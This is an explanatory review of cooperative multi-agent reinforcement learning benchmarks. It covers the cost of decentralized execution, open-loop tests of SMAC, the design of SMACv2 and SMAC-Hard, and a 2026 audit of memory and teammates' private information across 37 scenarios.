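In one simple game, the score lost to decentralized execution can be calculated exactly. The game has n agents in a ring, each holding a private random bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All agents simultaneously name the next agent's bit. The team scores 1 if everyone is right and 0 otherwise.

A central controller sees all the bits and always scores 1. The best that separate agents can do is 2^(1−n), which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.125 for four. The proof takes three steps:

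1. Each agent sees only its own bit, so its strategy is a rule that turns that bit into a guess. Randomizing does not help, because a random strategy is an average over fixed rules and cannot beat the best of them.
2. Fix the rules and suppose that everyone is right. Agent 1's bit then determines its guess, which must be agent 2's bit. That determines agent 2's guess, which must be agent 3's bit, and so on round the ring. For each value of agent 1's bit, at most one arrangement of the other bits makes everyone right.
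3. Agent 1's bit has two possible values, so at most 2 of the 2^n equally likely arrangements succeed. The probability of success is at most 2/2^n = 2^(1−n).

The team reaches this bound if every agent names its own bit, which works whenever all the bits are equal.

The ring is a case of the guessing game that Riis studied in *Graph Entropy, Network Coding and Guessing games* (2007). In his version, 100 players each roll a die and must name their own number after seeing only the other 99. If they all assume that the total is divisible by six, they all guess correctly with probability 1/6, which is 6^99 times better than guessing independently. Similarly, if each agent in a ring sees every bit except the one it has to name, and all agents assume that the sum of the bits is even, the team succeeds half the time, however many agents there are. Letting agents see more reduces the loss from decentralization,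 and small changes to the rules can remove it.

| Ring of four agents | Central control | Best separate policies | Cost of decentralized execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees its own bit; all must be right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Each sees every bit except the one it names; all must be right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bits are the same in every episode; all must be right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone sees every bit; all must be right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
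| Agents can send their bits as messages first; all must be right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each sees its own bit; reward is the fraction who are right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the bits never change, the agents can learn them during training and give the same answers every time. The agents can also succeed if each sends its bit to the neighbour who has to name it. If a helper who sees all the bits broadcasts to the team instead, n − 1 bits are enough. The helper announces whether agents 1 and 2 have equal bits, then agents 2 and 3, and so on, and each agent works out its neighbour's bit from its own. Gadouleau and Riis (2010), in *Graph-theoretical Constructions for Graph Entropy and Network Coding Based Communications*, call the smallest sufficient broadcast the information defect. A general bound that they cite implies that the broadcast for the ring must have at least n − 1 bits.

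The effect of team size depends on the reward, even though the agents have the same information in both versions. When everyone must be right, the loss from decentralization rises from 0.5 with two agents towards 1 as the ring grows. When the reward is the fraction who are right, each agent is right half the time whatever rule it follows, because its own bit is unrelated to its neighbour's. The separate agents therefore score 0.5 for every n, and the loss stays at 0.5.

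The ring also shows the loss from decentralized execution separately from the benefit of centralized training. Suppose four agents must all be right, and each learns either to repeat its own bit or to reverse it. If an even number reverse, the team scores 0.125, the best possible without central control. If an odd number reverse, their rules contradict each other around the ring and the team never succeeds. Agents that learn their rules independently could end up in either situation, while joint training can ensure that the rules fit together. This raises the score by at most 0.125, a seventh of what central control would then add. With the fractional reward, every set of rules scores 0.5, so joint training adds nothing and all decentralized methods tie. A central controller would score twice as much.

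### Two arguments from scores

Two arguments lead from benchmark scores to conclusions about decentralization. Argument A concludes that decentralization costs little:

1. Decentralized methods tie with their rivals on the testbed.
2. The testbed makes agents need what their teammates know.
3. Its team sizes are representative of the teams that the conclusion is about.
4. Both sides had equally good training and tuning.
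5. So decentralization costs little.

A tie supports a conclusion about decentralized execution only if one of the tied methods uses central control. In the ring with a fractional reward, IPPO and QMIX would tie at 0.5, half of what a central controller would score. The measurements must also be precise enough to rule out a difference that matters, and the range of scores must allow such a difference to appear. Two methods that both win every battle would tie even if one of them were much better on harder maps.

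An agent needs its teammates' knowledge only if that knowledge would change its best action and it cannot work it out from its own history, so showing that each agent's view is limited is not enough. One test is to train a team whose members see only the time step. If it scores as well as a team with full use of its observations, the scenario can hardly be a test of hidden information. Another test is to give agents their teammates' observations during execution and retrain them. An increase in return shows that the information is useful. The lack of an increase is weaker evidence that it is not, because training may have failed to make use of it.

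Measuring the effect of team size would require results on the same task with increasing numbers of agents and the same reward rule. A gap that stays flat from two agents to four does not show what happens at thirty. The reward rule must be fixed because, in the ring, going from two agents to four either raises the gap from 0.5 to 0.875 or leaves it at 0.5, depending on the rule.

Equal treatment in training is hard to define. Bhustali and colleagues gave their on-policy methods 20 million steps and their off-policy methods, which reuse old experience, 2.5 million. Giving both the same number of steps would not obviously have been fairer. To judge whether a comparison is fair, it would help to have the number of settings tried for each method, learning curves that have levelled off, and ideally a near-optimal reference for both centralized and decentralized control. Without such a reference,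 a tie may mean only that the central controller fell further short of its best possible performance in training.

Argument B runs in the opposite direction and has fewer premises:

1. Central control wins on the testbed.
2. The testbed's score includes what central control costs to run.
3. So central control is better in practice.

Xu and colleagues replaced the separate policies of four CTDE methods with their central network, and the results matched or beat the originals on SMAC, MPE and RWARE. They also doubt that these testbeds support the usual case for decentralization, since most scenarios have few agents and MPE agents often see each other's positions. They conclude that centralized policies still have significant advantages and deserve more study, but they make no claim about practice.

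Xu and colleagues switched off the agents' views of each other in Spread, which can put decentralized execution at a disadvantage that it does not have in the standard version, so their result there is about the modified scenario. A policy that pools the agents' observations could also win because its network is easier to train, rather than because of the pooled information. Training the same network with the teammates' observations blanked out would help distinguish these explanations.

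Testing the premise about running costs requires a testbed in which messages are limited, late, unreliable or penalized, and in which the time taken to compute an action counts. Researchers could also measure how far the central controller's return falls when its information arrives one step late, then two, and compare those delays with the ones in the network where they plan to use it. If its lead disappears at realistic delays, the result supports central control only where communication has almost no delay. Penalizing messages can also reverse a ranking. In the ring of four, central control scores 1 and separate agents score 0.125. If each agent must send its bit to a controller, with a penalty of 0.25 per bit, central control scores 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, which is less than the separate agents score without sending anything.

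## Randomness and hidden information: the open-loop test of SMAC and the design of SMACv2

Argument A requires a testbed in which agents depend on what their teammates know. SMAC's limited sight range does not ensure this if every battle unfolds in much the same way, because a team can then learn its moves in advance and ignore most of what it sees. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how far this is true of SMAC by training agents that could see almost nothing, and then built a less predictable version, SMACv2.

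### Why a predictable battle needs no observations

Suppose a scenario always starts in the same state, nothing after that depends on chance, and the team's agents choose their actions without randomizing.

1. At the first step, each agent receives the same observation in every episode, so it takes the same action in every episode.
2. The starting state and those actions determine the second state, so each agent's second observation and second action are also the same every time.
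3. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so anyone who has watched one episode can write down each agent's complete list of actions.

An agent that takes its actions from this list earns the same return as one that responds to what it sees. A policy like the first agent's, which depends only on the time step and the agent's identity, is called open-loop, and one that responds to observations is called closed-loop.

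The argument also covers a central controller, because its actions in a predictable world are the same every time too. In general, the best returns follow the order

V_open-loop ≤ V_separate ≤ V_central

and in a fully predictable scenario all three are equal. Decentralized execution then loses nothing, however little each agent can see. The ring of private bits behaves this way when the bits are the same in every episode.

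Randomness is necessary for decentralization to matter, but not sufficient. If a coin toss decides which side the enemy attacks from, and every agent sees the result, no fixed script works in both cases. The agents have to observe the result, but they don't need each other's observations.

### Hidden information that matters

Ellis and colleagues therefore ask for more than a limited view. Their criterion, meaningful partial observability, requires one agent to observe something relevant to another agent's present or future choice that the other agent can neither see nor infer.

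In a warehouse, for example, robot 1 may pass a requested shelf while already carrying another. Robot 2 is empty and two aisles away, deciding which way to search. Robot 1's observation would change robot 2's best move, but robot 2 cannot get this information from its own three-by-three view.

In SMAC, an agent can lack information that a teammate has without needing it. For example, one Marine may see an enemy at a distance of eight, while a second Marine is twelve away from the same enemy and cannot see it. The second Marine could not shoot at that distance anyway, and it will see the enemy at nine, before the enemy comes into range at six. Earlier warning could still help it choose where to move, but enemies in SMAC start from the same place every time, so it can learn where they come from.

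Information that no agent has, such as which shelf the warehouse will request next, doesn't qualify either, because robot 1 cannot pass it on.

### Playing SMAC from a script

Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX on SMAC's scenarios. The open-loop agents observed only the time step and their own identity, while the closed-loop agents received the usual observations plus the time step. Both versions could use the global state during training, as CTDE methods normally do, so the comparison isolates what information agents need when they act. The researchers trained open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved, and ran three training seeds for each result.

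Open-loop MAPPO performed indistinguishably from closed-loop MAPPO on bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, it did much worse than closed-loop MAPPO but still reached high win rates. It learned nothing on corridor or 2c_vs_64zg. Open-loop QMIX, however, did well on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. The only scenarios on which neither method found a good open-loop policy were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

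A winning script exists for 2c_vs_64zg, but MAPPO didn't learn it. The same could be true of the four unsolved scenarios, so an open-loop failure is weaker evidence than an open-loop success.

The open-loop agents also received some information about the battle through SMAC's action mask. Suppose that at step 20 an agent's policy prefers to attack enemy 1, then enemy 2, then to step forward. The mask removes any attack that is impossible at that moment, so the agent shoots enemy 1 if it is in range, otherwise enemy 2, and otherwise advances. When enemy 1 dies, every agent with the same preferences switches to enemy 2, so the team focuses its fire and adapts to the battle without any observations. The results therefore overstate how predictable SMAC is. But each agent's mask contains only what that agent could work out from its own view, so agents that win this way still make no use of their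 teammates' private information.

The clearest cases for Argument A are the four scenarios where the open-loop policy did as well as the full policy. If a team wins nearly every battle without observing it, a central controller can add almost nothing, and a tie between methods is no evidence about decentralization elsewhere. One of the four, bane_vs_bane, has 24 agents. Only one of SMAC's 14 original scenarios, 27m_vs_30m, has a larger team, and the open-loop policy still won often there. These two scenarios are therefore poor evidence that large teams cope well with hidden information.

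Ellis and colleagues report that open-loop policies did significantly worse overall, with a large gap on many maps, so the results don't show that SMAC as a whole is a memory test. But a large gap doesn't establish meaningful partial observability either, because it measures the value of an agent's own observations, not its teammates'. For example, a Stalker that has to see a Zealot coming before it retreats needs its own observations, but it may not need its teammates'.

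### Predicting QMIX's values with the inputs blanked out

Ellis and colleagues also examined the question using the values that QMIX learns. If the battlefield situation matters, the team's expected return should be hard to predict from the time step alone. For each scenario, they recorded episodes from three trained QMIX teams, using 8,192 from each for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network with the same architecture to reproduce the original team's values with some of its inputs set to zero. One version hid every feature of the state and observations, leaving the network with little more than the time step. Another hid nothing, to show how much error remains with complete inputs.

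When everything was hidden, the typical error was 5 to 10% of the mean value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. The table gives averages over whole episodes for seven SMAC scenarios, alongside the open-loop results.

| SMAC scenario | Best open-loop result | Error, everything hidden | Error, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | High win rate, below closed-loop | 5.1% | 3.6% |
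| 8m_vs_9m | High win rate, below closed-loop | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Good with QMIX only | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| corridor | No good policy | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | No good policy | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | No good policy | 21% | 14% |

The four scenarios where the open-loop policies failed also have the four largest errors. But the two experiments lead to different conclusions about how much observations matter. Ellis and colleagues interpret the low errors as showing that observations barely inform the values, but no open-loop policy worked in corridor, where the error is under 8%.

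One reason is that a small error in a value can lead to a bad decision. The mean value in corridor is 7.0 and the error is 0.55. If attacking the right Zergling instead of the wrong one adds 0.2 to the value, the network isn't accurate enough to identify which one to attack.

Another limitation is that the recorded battles all came from competent teams. A team that reacts well to every deviation may produce battles that look alike. Low prediction error therefore shows that a trained team's battles follow a regular course, but not whether the agents needed their observations to keep them on it. The open-loop experiment is the better test because it removes the agents' observations while they act.

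### What SMACv2 changes

SMACv2 keeps the StarCraft engine and the small battles but makes three changes.

**Random teams.** StarCraft units from different races cannot fight on the same side, so each scenario uses three unit types from a single race (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). For every episode, the simulator draws each unit's type at random. Two ordinary types have a probability of 45% each, and a special type has 10%. The special type is the powerful Colossus for the Protoss, the healing Medivac for the Terrans and the Baneling, which explodes on contact, for the Zerg. The enemy army gets the same types as the learning team, plus extra random units in the harder scenarios. A Protoss team of five has no Colossus in about 59% of battles (0.9^5), so agents have to cope both with and without one.

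**Random starting positions.** In some battles, allied units start at random places on one side of the map and enemies start at the mirror-image positions. In others, the allies start in the middle and the enemies surround them along the four diagonals.

SMAC gives all units the same sight range and the same shooting range. SMACv2 uses the values from StarCraft II instead, but sets a minimum attack range of two because melee units were otherwise too hard to control.

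SMACv2 has 15 scenarios, five for each race. Three are symmetric battles of 5, 10 and 20 units a side, and in the other two the team is outnumbered, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Each agent also observes its own position on the map, which SMAC did not provide. The probabilities are the same in training and testing, so a team is tested on new battles of the kinds it trained on.

These changes defeat a fixed script, because the agent that was a Stalker in the last battle may be a Zealot in this one, and a Zealot that copied a Stalker's retreats would never hit an enemy. But they hide less from the agents than they seem to, because in the mirror-image battles an agent that knows its own starting position also knows where one enemy starts, even if it can't see that far.

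### Results after ten million steps

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, for 10 million steps with three seeds. They tuned two settings each for QMIX and MAPPO and added an open-loop version of MAPPO as a control.

The open-loop team failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. Repeating the regression experiment on the five-unit maps supported this result. Hiding everything raised the error by 12 percentage points for Protoss, 15 for Terran and 18 for Zerg, compared with at most 7 in any SMAC scenario. Enemy health was the most informative single feature.

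On the symmetric maps, win rates were roughly even. They were very low when the team was outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23, and the Zerg maps were the hardest for every method. QMIX generally did best, with large leads over MAPPO on the 20-against-20 and 10-against-11 Protoss maps. IPPO and MAPPO performed nearly identically. MAPPO was still improving at the end of training on several of the larger maps, so the ranking may depend on when training stopped.

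Ellis and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time, using MAPPO on the five-unit maps. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles. Using a single unit type also made the battles much easier, while the true ranges made only a small difference. In a separate comparison, a feed-forward policy did significantly worse than a recurrent one but still learned reasonable behaviour. They conclude that SMACv2 is hard mainly because agents must handle many different battles, and that partial observability plays a smaller part.

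SMACv2 is therefore a good test of whether agents use their observations, but a much weaker test of whether they need their teammates' observations. Memory helps an agent recover what it saw earlier, so a benefit from memory is not evidence that the agent lacks information a teammate has. A 2026 audit of 37 scenarios directly tests whether agents need their teammates' information on SMACv2-style maps.

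### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Win rates have risen since then. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the best 10-million-step results among recent work. Its method, MACA, keeps MAPPO's local policies but changes how the critic assigns credit. It compares the value of the actions taken with three baselines, which average over the actions of the whole team, the agent alone, or the agent and the teammates most closely tied to it. The table compares MACA's five-against-five results with those of MAPPO from the same experiments and with the highest scores reported elsewhere.

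| Method | Training | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 10 million steps | 56.5% | 50.5% | 42.3% |
| MACA | 10 million steps | 79.0% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
| MARL-GPT | Recorded expert play | 89% | 93% | 74% |

MACA did almost as well with ten units a side, scoring 75.8%, 75.0% and 62.9%. Its tests left out the 20-unit maps and all the maps where the team is outnumbered, which is where Ellis and colleagues had found the lowest win rates.

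*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) obtained the highest scores by training one transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on recorded expert play. The experts were teams trained with independent PPO until they stopped improving. The transformer learned from 400 million examples of their play, along with data from a football game and a robot navigation task. It chooses each agent's action from that agent's own observations alone. Its scores cannot be ranked against MACA's, because producing the training data took far more than 10 million steps. They do show that separate agents can win about nine in ten Protoss and Terran battles, so win rates near 50% reflected the limits of training in 2022 more than a limit on what decentralized agents can do. Decentralization could still account for some of the remaining 7 to 26 points, but finding out would require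 testing a central controller on the same maps.

Comparing results across papers is risky even when the method and map are the same. On the five-unit Protoss map, *MAGIC* (2026) reports 66.5% for its own method and 47.5% for MAPPO, nine points less than MAPPO scored in the MACA experiments. It reports 36.8% for QMIX, although Ellis and colleagues had found QMIX generally ahead of MAPPO. The choice of metric can also change how methods compare. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method earned slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often, because SMACv2 kept SMAC's reward for damage.

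### The Extended Partial Observability Challenge

Ellis and colleagues knew that random battles alone would not make teammates' information matter. They added a variant, the Extended Partial Observability Challenge (EPO), with one map per race and six allies against five enemies. It works as follows:

1. The first agent to see a particular enemy goes on seeing it normally whenever it is in range. If two agents spot it at the same step, the simulator picks one at random.
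2. At that moment, the simulator makes a separate random draw for each of the other agents. With probability *p*, the agent will be able to see this enemy when it comes into range. Otherwise the enemy stays invisible to that agent, even at close quarters.
3. If the first observer dies, the next ally to have the enemy in range becomes its guaranteed observer, and the simulator repeats the draw for everyone else.
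4. The simulator no longer supplies the action mask. An agent that tries an impossible attack simply wastes the step.

At *p* = 1, every agent sees every enemy in range, as in SMACv2. At *p* = 0, the recommended setting, only one agent at a time sees each enemy. This satisfies the definition of meaningful partial observability because one agent can know that a nearby enemy is almost dead while the teammate that should finish it off can neither see the enemy nor infer its presence from a mask. Agents have no message channel, so they have to communicate through their behaviour, for example through attacks that teammates can see.

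QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving the task in several cases with *p* = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with *p* = 0. The gap was generally smaller for QMIX, which Ellis and colleagues suggest may make better use of the global state in training.

The result at *p* = 0.5 is more surprising, because it was close to the result at *p* = 0 even though an average of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 of the six agents could see each enemy. Ellis and colleagues infer that communication would have to be quite reliable to help. The random draws may also have made learning harder and cancelled some of the benefit of the extra sight.

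The designers had to adjust the challenge before a gap appeared between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. With the action mask in place, the two settings differed little, which confirms how much information the mask gives an agent. The gap was also smaller with five agents against five, and the researchers suggest that those agents were too busy with basic skills for the choice of target to matter much. EPO therefore shows that hidden information can be decisive in a StarCraft battle, under rules that its designers chose for that purpose.

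The gap between *p* = 1 and *p* = 0 also doesn't measure the performance lost to decentralized execution, because changing *p* changes the rules. At *p* = 0, a controller that pooled all six agents' observations would see an enemy only while it was within range of the enemy's assigned observer, even if the enemy was standing next to another agent. Training such a controller at *p* = 0 would measure the loss directly.

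### The opponent follows the same orders

Even with random teams and starting positions, the enemy's behaviour remains predictable. Samvelyan and colleagues described the enemy army as under the control of StarCraft's built-in AI. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight imitation of SMAC, questioned this because the enemy's tactics looked so simple. It tested the same random agents with the same random seed at every difficulty level on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. The enemy behaved identically each time, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. After a further test with the AI player removed from the game, the paper concluded that the built-in AI almost certainly gives no orders. Instead, a short script in each map file sends the enemy units towards a point, usually where the allies start, and tells them to attack whatever they meet on the way. The difficulty setting,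 which SMAC's rules forbid researchers to change, therefore seems to have no effect.

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a flaw in the same script. Enemy units sometimes reach the allies' starting point without meeting anyone and get stuck there. A team can hide until this happens and then kill them one at a time. Many trained teams win 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way, even though it is one of the four scenarios that no open-loop policy solved. A team can therefore need observations to win a scenario and still rely on a trick that works only against this opponent.

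Deng and colleagues tested the effect of a less predictable enemy on 10m_vs_11m. They trained QMIX and MAPPO for 2 million steps against an enemy that always attacks the nearest unit, one that always attacks the weakest, and one that picks one of these two rules at random. Both methods won all or nearly all their battles against each fixed rule. Against the enemy that picked at random, QMIX won 36.88% of its battles and MAPPO won 39.38%.

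The drop occurs because the right tactic depends on how the enemy chooses its targets. A wounded Marine should retreat if the enemy attacks the nearest unit, but if the enemy attacks the weakest, the Marine should step forward to draw fire while its teammates shoot. Until the agents have identified the rule, either choice may be wrong. The rule is hidden information, but decentralization adds little to the difficulty of finding it, because no teammate knows it at the start and a central controller would have to discover it from the same battle. Pooling observations might help the team identify it a little sooner.

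SMAC-HARD, the testbed that Deng and colleagues built, extends this to 23 scenarios. A large language model writes the opponent's scripts, and the simulator chooses among them at random. The four scenarios that a blind MAPPO team could play as well as a sighted one became harder to different degrees:

| Scenario | QMIX on SMAC-HARD | MAPPO on SMAC-HARD |
|---|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane | 98% | 91% |
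| 1c3s5z | 96% | 54% |
| 2s3z | 41% | 87% |
| 3s5z | 36% | 72% |

These are win rates after 10 million steps, a budget at which nearly all methods come close to 100% on the original maps. Randomness accounts for only part of the difference, because some of the new scripts are also better than the old one. In 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight one Zealot. SMAC's Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is attacking, so the two can take turns distracting it. The new Zealot keeps chasing one Marine, and all five methods that Deng and colleagues tried lost every battle against it.

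They also took teams trained for 10 million steps against the original opponent and tested them against the new ones without further training. In 12 of the 23 scenarios, none of the four methods won a battle. The main exceptions were scenarios with Stalkers against Zealots. With three Stalkers, QMIX won 34% of battles against three Zealots, 75% against four and 53% against five. Deng and colleagues explain that an aggressive attack is enough to beat three Zealots in the original game, while a team facing four or five has to learn kiting, which also works against other opponents.

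Later papers have used SMAC-HARD for further tests. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) reports that its extension of QMIX beat every method it was compared with on both SMACv2 and SMAC-HARD. *SLICR* (2026) adds opponents that are trained teams, frozen after training, and keeps some strategies out of the training set. A team that had memorized one opponent's habits would have no advantage against the held-out strategies.

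## Memory and teammates' private information: a 2026 audit of 37 scenarios

Random battles make agents depend on their own observations, but the agents may still have no use for their teammates' observations. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of dependence in 37 scenarios from seven suites. Fifteen of these bear directly on the testbeds discussed so far: three from MPE, nine SMAX maps modelled on SMAC, and three modelled on SMACv2. The rest come from MaBrax, where several agents each control a few joints of one simulated robot; Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own; and two versions of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The audit did not include RWARE or SMAC itself.

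### The memory gap

In each scenario, Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with a feed-forward policy and with a recurrent one. They tuned the settings for every scenario, ran 10 seeds and kept the training lengths from earlier work, which ranged from 10 million steps in MPE and SMAX to 10 billion in Hanabi. The agents did not share parameters, so their IPPO meets Amato's strict definition of independent learning. They ran only IPPO in the first version of Overcooked, because every agent there sees everything and a central critic would add nothing.

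Their measure of the value of memory is a difference in returns:

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward)

The audit compared runs with the same seed and algorithm using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. It counted memory as helpful if the test was significant at the 5% level and the recurrent policy's actions depended on its history.

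### Five measures of dependence

The other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time, so an onlooker's uncertainty about the turn is one bit. If the robot always turns towards a requested shelf that it can see, knowing its observation removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between observation and action is one bit. If it turns towards the shelf only 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If it ignores the shelf, the mutual information is zero.

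Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), is the information X adds about Y when Z is already known. Suppose the robot turns towards a shelf that left its view two steps ago. The history then contains the full bit of information about the turn, while the current observation contains none.

In the formulas below, o is an agent's current observation, a is its action, and h is its history up to the previous step. U is uncertainty, and i and j are two teammates.

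- **Observation–action relevance**, I(oᵢ; aᵢ), is high when an agent mostly reacts to what it sees now.
- **History–action relevance**, I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ), is high when the agent's past helps predict its action beyond what the current observation predicts.
- **Private information flow**, I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ), is high when what agent i has seen helps predict agent j's action, for someone who already knows everything that j has seen.
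- **Action–action coupling**, I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ), is high when two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations do not explain.
- **Directed action information** is the average over the episode of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ), and is high when agent i's past helps predict what agent j does next.

Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the total uncertainty that could be removed, so that it lies between 0 and 1. History–action relevance becomes I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ) / U(aᵢ | oᵢ), and private information flow becomes I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ) / U(aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ).

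### From an estimate to a yes or no

These quantities cannot be calculated exactly from recorded episodes, so the audit estimates them by comparing each moment with its 25 nearest neighbours in the data. It represents the history by the network's internal state for recurrent policies and by the last three steps for feed-forward ones. With limited data, such estimates are above zero even when the variables are unrelated, and Tessera and colleagues warn that this bias is worse with long histories and many actions.

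To correct for this, they shuffle each agent's actions within each episode, which preserves how often the agent takes each action but breaks the link between each action and its context. They re-estimate the measure on five shuffled copies and count the property as present if the original value exceeds the average of the five.

Tessera and colleagues then take the largest value over all agents and training configurations (up to four). A property counts as absent from a scenario only if no agent shows it under any configuration. They call this rule conservative, which is true for claims of absence, but one agent in one configuration is enough to establish presence.

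The PyPI page for the released package, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, includes an example with random observations and random actions, where no real dependence exists. Private information flow came out at 0.0377 against a shuffled baseline of 0.0355, and directed action information at 0.0365 against 0.0360. Both would count as present under the rule as the paper states it, but the package rejects them because it also requires a margin of 0.01 over the baseline.

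The memory result does not have this weakness. History–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, so the finding of where memory helped depended only on the comparison of returns.

### Results

| Suite | Memory helped | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC-style maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
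| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on popular benchmarks often does not require the reasoning that makes Dec-POMDPs hard. Their main evidence is that memory helped in only 43% of scenarios. In their audit, MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria.

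Memory helped in 43% of the scenarios, but that figure depends heavily on which scenarios the audit included. Overcooked accounts for 16 of the 21 scenarios where memory did not help, and in five of those 16 the agents see everything, so memory would not be expected to matter. Without Overcooked, memory helped in 16 of 21 scenarios, including all 15 in MPE and SMAX.

### Where memory did not help

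A recurrent policy can learn to ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is always at least as good as the best feed-forward one. When a recurrent team scores lower, the cause is therefore training. In the fully observable Overcooked layouts, the median difference (recurrent minus feed-forward) was −220 in one layout, −40 and −36 in two others, and zero in the remaining two, so recurrent networks are evidently harder to train there. In the second version of Overcooked, which hides information, the recurrent teams scored lower in 9 of 11 layouts. Memory may have helped in some of these, but not enough to make up for the harder training.

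The explanation is different in Hanabi, where the recurrent teams' median advantage was 0.28 points out of a maximum of 25 and was not significant. An earlier paper by the same group, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), found the same near-tie and noted that each player's observation listed the entire discard pile. Players therefore do not have to remember which cards have gone. In MaBrax, the paper suggests, a joint's current angle and speed already determine the best force to apply.

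Agents that train together can also remove the need for memory by becoming predictable. The 2025 study tested this with a game in which each of four agents picks an action and guesses what the others will pick, and the team is rewarded for the accuracy of the guesses. Each agent observes its two neighbours' previous actions. Recurrent IPPO teams scored 9.97 and feed-forward teams 9.59. Teams that received no observations, not even the time step, still scored 8.94 and 9.23 respectively, because the agents had settled on routines that were easy to guess.

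Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with partners that cycle through the actions on a fixed schedule. The scores of all four types of team fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. They also trained new agents alongside these partners, which began each episode at a random point in their cycle. The recurrent agents learned to predict the partners, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the agents without observations failed. Whether memory helps in this game therefore depends on the partners. All the teams in the 2026 audit trained and played with the same partners throughout.

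### Memory gains on maps that a script can win

The SMAX results seem to conflict with the open-loop test, in which agents that saw little beyond the time step did well on many SMAC maps. A team that can win without observing the battle should not need to remember it either. The conflict is clearest in five of the scenarios that appear in both studies.

| Scenario | Open-loop policy in SMAC | Median gain in return from memory in SMAX |
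|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | As good as a policy with observations | 1.24 |
| 3s5z | As good as a policy with observations | 1.17 |
| 5m_vs_6m | No good policy found | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy found | 0.34 |
| 6h_vs_8z | No good policy found | 0.17 |

The maximum SMAX return is about 2, so the gains in the first two rows are very large. Memory helped most on the two maps where a script had been enough, and less on the three where no script had worked.

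One possible reason is that a recurrent policy can track time. Its internal state changes at every step even if the observation stays the same, so it can learn to carry out a fixed sequence of actions. A feed-forward policy cannot do this unless the time step is part of its input. Tessera and colleagues list their network sizes and learning rates but do not state whether the time step was among the inputs. If it was not, some of the benefit of memory may come only from tracking time.

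This explanation is an inference that the audit did not test. The feed-forward agents could also estimate the time from the battle, since units move and lose health as it goes on. Memory could also help by recording enemies that have gone out of sight, which would be a response to hidden information. The gains are hard to compare in size, because a map on which both teams do badly leaves little room for a large gain, and a script that wins in SMAC may not win in SMAX. Adding the time step to both policies' inputs would separate the explanations. If the gap closed, the recurrent agents had been using memory to track time; otherwise, they were remembering something about the battle, though not necessarily anything that only a teammate had seen.

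### Three tasks in MPE

MPE makes it easier to see what the measures detect, because its scenarios are small and differ mainly in what each agent can see and send. Memory raised the median return by 14.8 in Speaker-Listener, 6.5 in Reference and 2.5 in Spread. The scenarios' returns are on different scales, so these gains do not show that memory is most useful in Speaker-Listener. Tessera and colleagues tracked the measures during training with recurrent MAPPO to study how the agents' behaviour developed.

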